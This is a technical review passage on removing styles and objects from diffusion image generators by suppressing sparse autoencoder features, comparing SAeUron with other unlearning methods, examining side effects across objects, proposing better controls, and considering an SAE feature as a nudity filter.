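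### How SAeUron removes a concept

In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) removed concepts by suppressing SAE features, without changing the generator's weights. They trained one SAE for styles and one for objects, each on a single cross-attention block of the UnlearnCanvas generator. The 81,600 training prompts differed from the test prompts but covered the same 20 objects and 50 of the styles.

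They choose features much as Surkov and colleagues did for the pig and the bunny, by comparing shares of the total activation, but they compare many images with and without the concept and do so at every denoising step. They then suppress the highest-scoring features wherever these are unusually active:

$$z_i'=\begin{cases}\gamma\,m_i\,z_i & \text{if } z_i>\bar z_i\\ z_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

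Here $z_i$ is the feature's activation, $\bar z_i$ its average over all images, $m_i$ its average over images with the concept, and $\gamma$ a negative number. If $\gamma$ is −1, $m_i$ is 2 and $z_i$ is 3, the new value is −6. The method therefore pushes the activation in the opposite direction instead of just switching the feature off.

For styles, one feature per step and a $\gamma$ of −1 were enough. For objects, Cywiński and Deja tuned the number of features and $\gamma$ separately for each object on validation prompts. They took the results for competing methods from Zhang and colleagues. Of these methods, UCE rewrites the cross-attention weights with a formula, and SalUn fine-tunes only the weights that seem most relevant to the concept. All figures are percentages.

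| Method | Style removed | Other styles kept | Objects kept | Object removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 98.6 | 81.0 | 94.0 | 92.2 | 55.8 | 44.2 |
| UCE | 98.4 | 60.2 | 47.7 | 94.3 | 39.4 | 34.7 |
| SalUn | 86.3 | 90.4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 96.4 | 99.6 |
| SAeUron | 95.8 | 99.1 | 99.4 | 78.8 | 95.5 | 95.6 |

SAeUron did very well on styles, removing nearly as much as ESD with far less damage. On objects, SalUn beat SAeUron on all three scores, and five of the nine rival methods removed the object more often. The benchmark may also suit SAEs unusually well, since the SAEs were trained on a small set of concepts, exactly the ones to be removed.

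### Cats, rabbits and fish

SAeUron's 95.5% accuracy on other objects is an average over 380 pairs of a removed and a retained object. In eight pairs, accuracy on the retained object fell below 50%. The table shows the five objects involved, with the classifier's accuracy in per cent.

| Removed | Cats | Dogs | Rabbits | Fish | Frogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 0.6 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 99.6 | 97.8 |
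| Dogs | 4.2 | 0.0 | 92.8 | 99.6 | 97.0 |
| Rabbits | 0.0 | 99.2 | 0.2 | 12.6 | 51.0 |
| Fish | 99.4 | 100.0 | 4.6 | 2.6 | 10.6 |
| Frogs | 99.0 | 100.0 | 54.6 | 48.8 | 0.0 |

Removing cats removed dogs and nearly all rabbits as well, yet average accuracy on the 19 other objects was still 87.5%.

Removing cats also damaged the model's images of dogs. Cywiński and Deja traced this to a feature, active on the animals' heads, that their method had selected for both animals during the first ten of 100 denoising steps. Interpretable methods have an advantage here, because a fine-tuned network doesn't provide a list of features to check. The diagnosis still needs a test. If it is correct, removing cats while leaving that feature alone should restore the dogs.

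Shared heads can't fully explain the damage, since removing the concept of fish ruined images of rabbits but not images of cats. Rabbits don't look much like fish, so researchers who check only concepts that seem similar to the target would miss this kind of damage. They should check every retained concept they can.

Later work tries to prevent such overlaps when training the SAE. In *SAEmnesia*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025) assign each concept to a single feature and train that feature to respond to it. They report a 9.2% improvement over SAeUron on objects. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) instead lets a concept use several features and trains the SAE to keep the activation patterns of different concepts apart. Both methods may well make removal cleaner, but they also change what a successful removal shows about an explanation.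 Cassano and colleagues take their training labels from the prompts and build the match between concept and feature into the SAE, so a successful removal is weaker evidence of how the generator had already organised its concepts.

### Removing styles with general-purpose dictionaries

Xu and colleagues tried a similar rule in SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, suppressing one feature per style. They reused the 30 middle-layer dictionaries from their steering experiments, which they had not trained for this purpose.

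The UnlearnCanvas style classifier recognised fewer than 10% of the styles in these generators' images, so they first trained a new classifier for each generator to replace it. They kept only the ten styles that both new classifiers recognised at least 80% of the time. For each style, they generated 40 images in that style, 360 in the other nine styles and 40 of plain objects.

For their main results, Xu and colleagues chose the dictionary that removed the target style most often while keeping average accuracy on other styles and on objects at 90% or more. This removed the style from 53.8% of images on SANA-Sprint and 44.0% on Nitro. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the same images were used to choose the dictionaries. They are still far below SAeUron's 95.8%, though the generators and classifiers also differ.

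Results again varied widely around the averages. On SANA-Sprint, the method removed mosaic, pencil drawing and Van Gogh every time, but neon lines only 2.5% of the time. On Nitro, it removed neon lines 90% of the time. Removing pencil drawing from Nitro lowered accuracy on the other styles to 77.8%, although the average for that dictionary was 94.9%. The old brushwork or mosaic pattern was still visible in some images that the classifier assigned to a different style.

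Their test of objects used prompts that didn't mention a style, so it doesn't cover the last row of the watercolour table, where the user asks for a cat in the removed style and should still get a cat.

### Does success support the explanation?

A removal can succeed because the feature represents the concept, or because a large change in almost any direction would have damaged the image. Cywiński and Deja's tuning results for cats, dogs and towers show why this matters. Setting $\gamma$ to zero just switches off the chosen features where they are unusually active. At that setting, the classifier failed to recognise the object in only 1% to 9% of images, even with 30 features. With 30 features and a $\gamma$ of −20, it failed in 97%.

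So the generator could still draw these objects without the features that supposedly stand for them. Other features, or other blocks, may carry the same information. The strong push shows that the features' directions can suppress a cat, but not that the generator needs those features to draw one. Cywiński and Deja compared their chosen features with random ones only for recognising objects from activations, not for removing objects.

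As a control for removal, Xu and colleagues suppressed a different style's feature in place of, for example, the watercolour feature, using that other style's own threshold and strength. In the two dictionaries behind the main results, the control removed the target style from only 3.5% of images on SANA-Sprint and 1.2% on Nitro.

This result supports the labels less strongly than it appears to, because the control's score equals the classifier's error rate on unmodified images for all ten styles on both generators. The mismatched feature probably did nothing, since a feature for mosaics is rarely active enough on a watercolour to pass its threshold. The control therefore shows that running the SAE doesn't itself destroy the style, but not what would happen if the intervention on a different feature were equally strong. In some other dictionaries, the mismatched features removed the target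 style from about half of the images.

A better control, proposed here, would use features that are about as active as the one being tested. To test a watercolour feature, researchers would generate watercolours of cats and look for features with other labels, such as fur, whiskers or plain background. They would keep those that exceed their thresholds at about as many image positions as the watercolour feature does, then suppress each one, adjusting the strength so that the activations change by the same amount.

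Suppose suppressing the watercolour feature removes the style from 96% of images. If suppressing the matched features removes it from only 10%, that is some evidence for the label. If it removes the style from 80%, most of the effect comes from the size of the intervention. The matched features' own labels can be tested too. In a watercolour of a cat, for example, suppressing the fur feature should spoil the cat but leave the style intact. Testing about 20 matched features per style would show how much the results vary between features.

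Two further runs would help to interpret the result. Setting the watercolour feature to zero would test whether the generator depends on it. Subtracting the dense difference between watercolours and other pictures, scaled to the same size, would test whether the removal needs a sparse feature.

### Filtering as the alternative

Anyone who runs a generator as a service can also avoid producing watercolours by rejecting prompts that mention them and checking finished images with a classifier. The comparisons above are only between removal methods and don't include such a filter. A filter is less useful when people run the model on their own computers, but so is an SAE, because detaching it restores the original generator exactly, as Cassano and colleagues point out. They count this as an advantage, which it is for an operator who may want to reverse a removal.

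An SAE feature could itself serve as the filter. Xu and colleagues tested this for nudity, a common target of content filters. They generated images from 40 scenes, with and without nudity in the prompt. They used half of the scenes to choose a feature and the other half to test it, and worded the prompts differently in each half. People labelled each image by what it showed, and the researchers dropped unclear cases. From 18,432 features, they picked the one that best separated images with nudity from images without it among the 77 images used for choosing.

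In the 118 test images, a random image with nudity scored higher on that feature than a random image without nudity 98% of the time. The images without nudity included 40 chosen to be difficult, such as images of swimwear and sports clothing. This result is more trustworthy than the style-removal scores because the researchers chose the feature before testing it on new scenes.

The feature might still reflect the prompt rather than the picture. Forty of the test images were generated from prompts for nudity, and people found nudity in 35 images overall, so few pictures can have differed from their prompts in this respect. Xu and colleagues also don't compare the feature with an ordinary image classifier, which would be easy to do on the same 118 images. To be useful, the feature would have to be more accurate than the classifier, because SANA-Sprint generated each image in a single step and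 reading its activations saves hardly any time over checking the finished picture.
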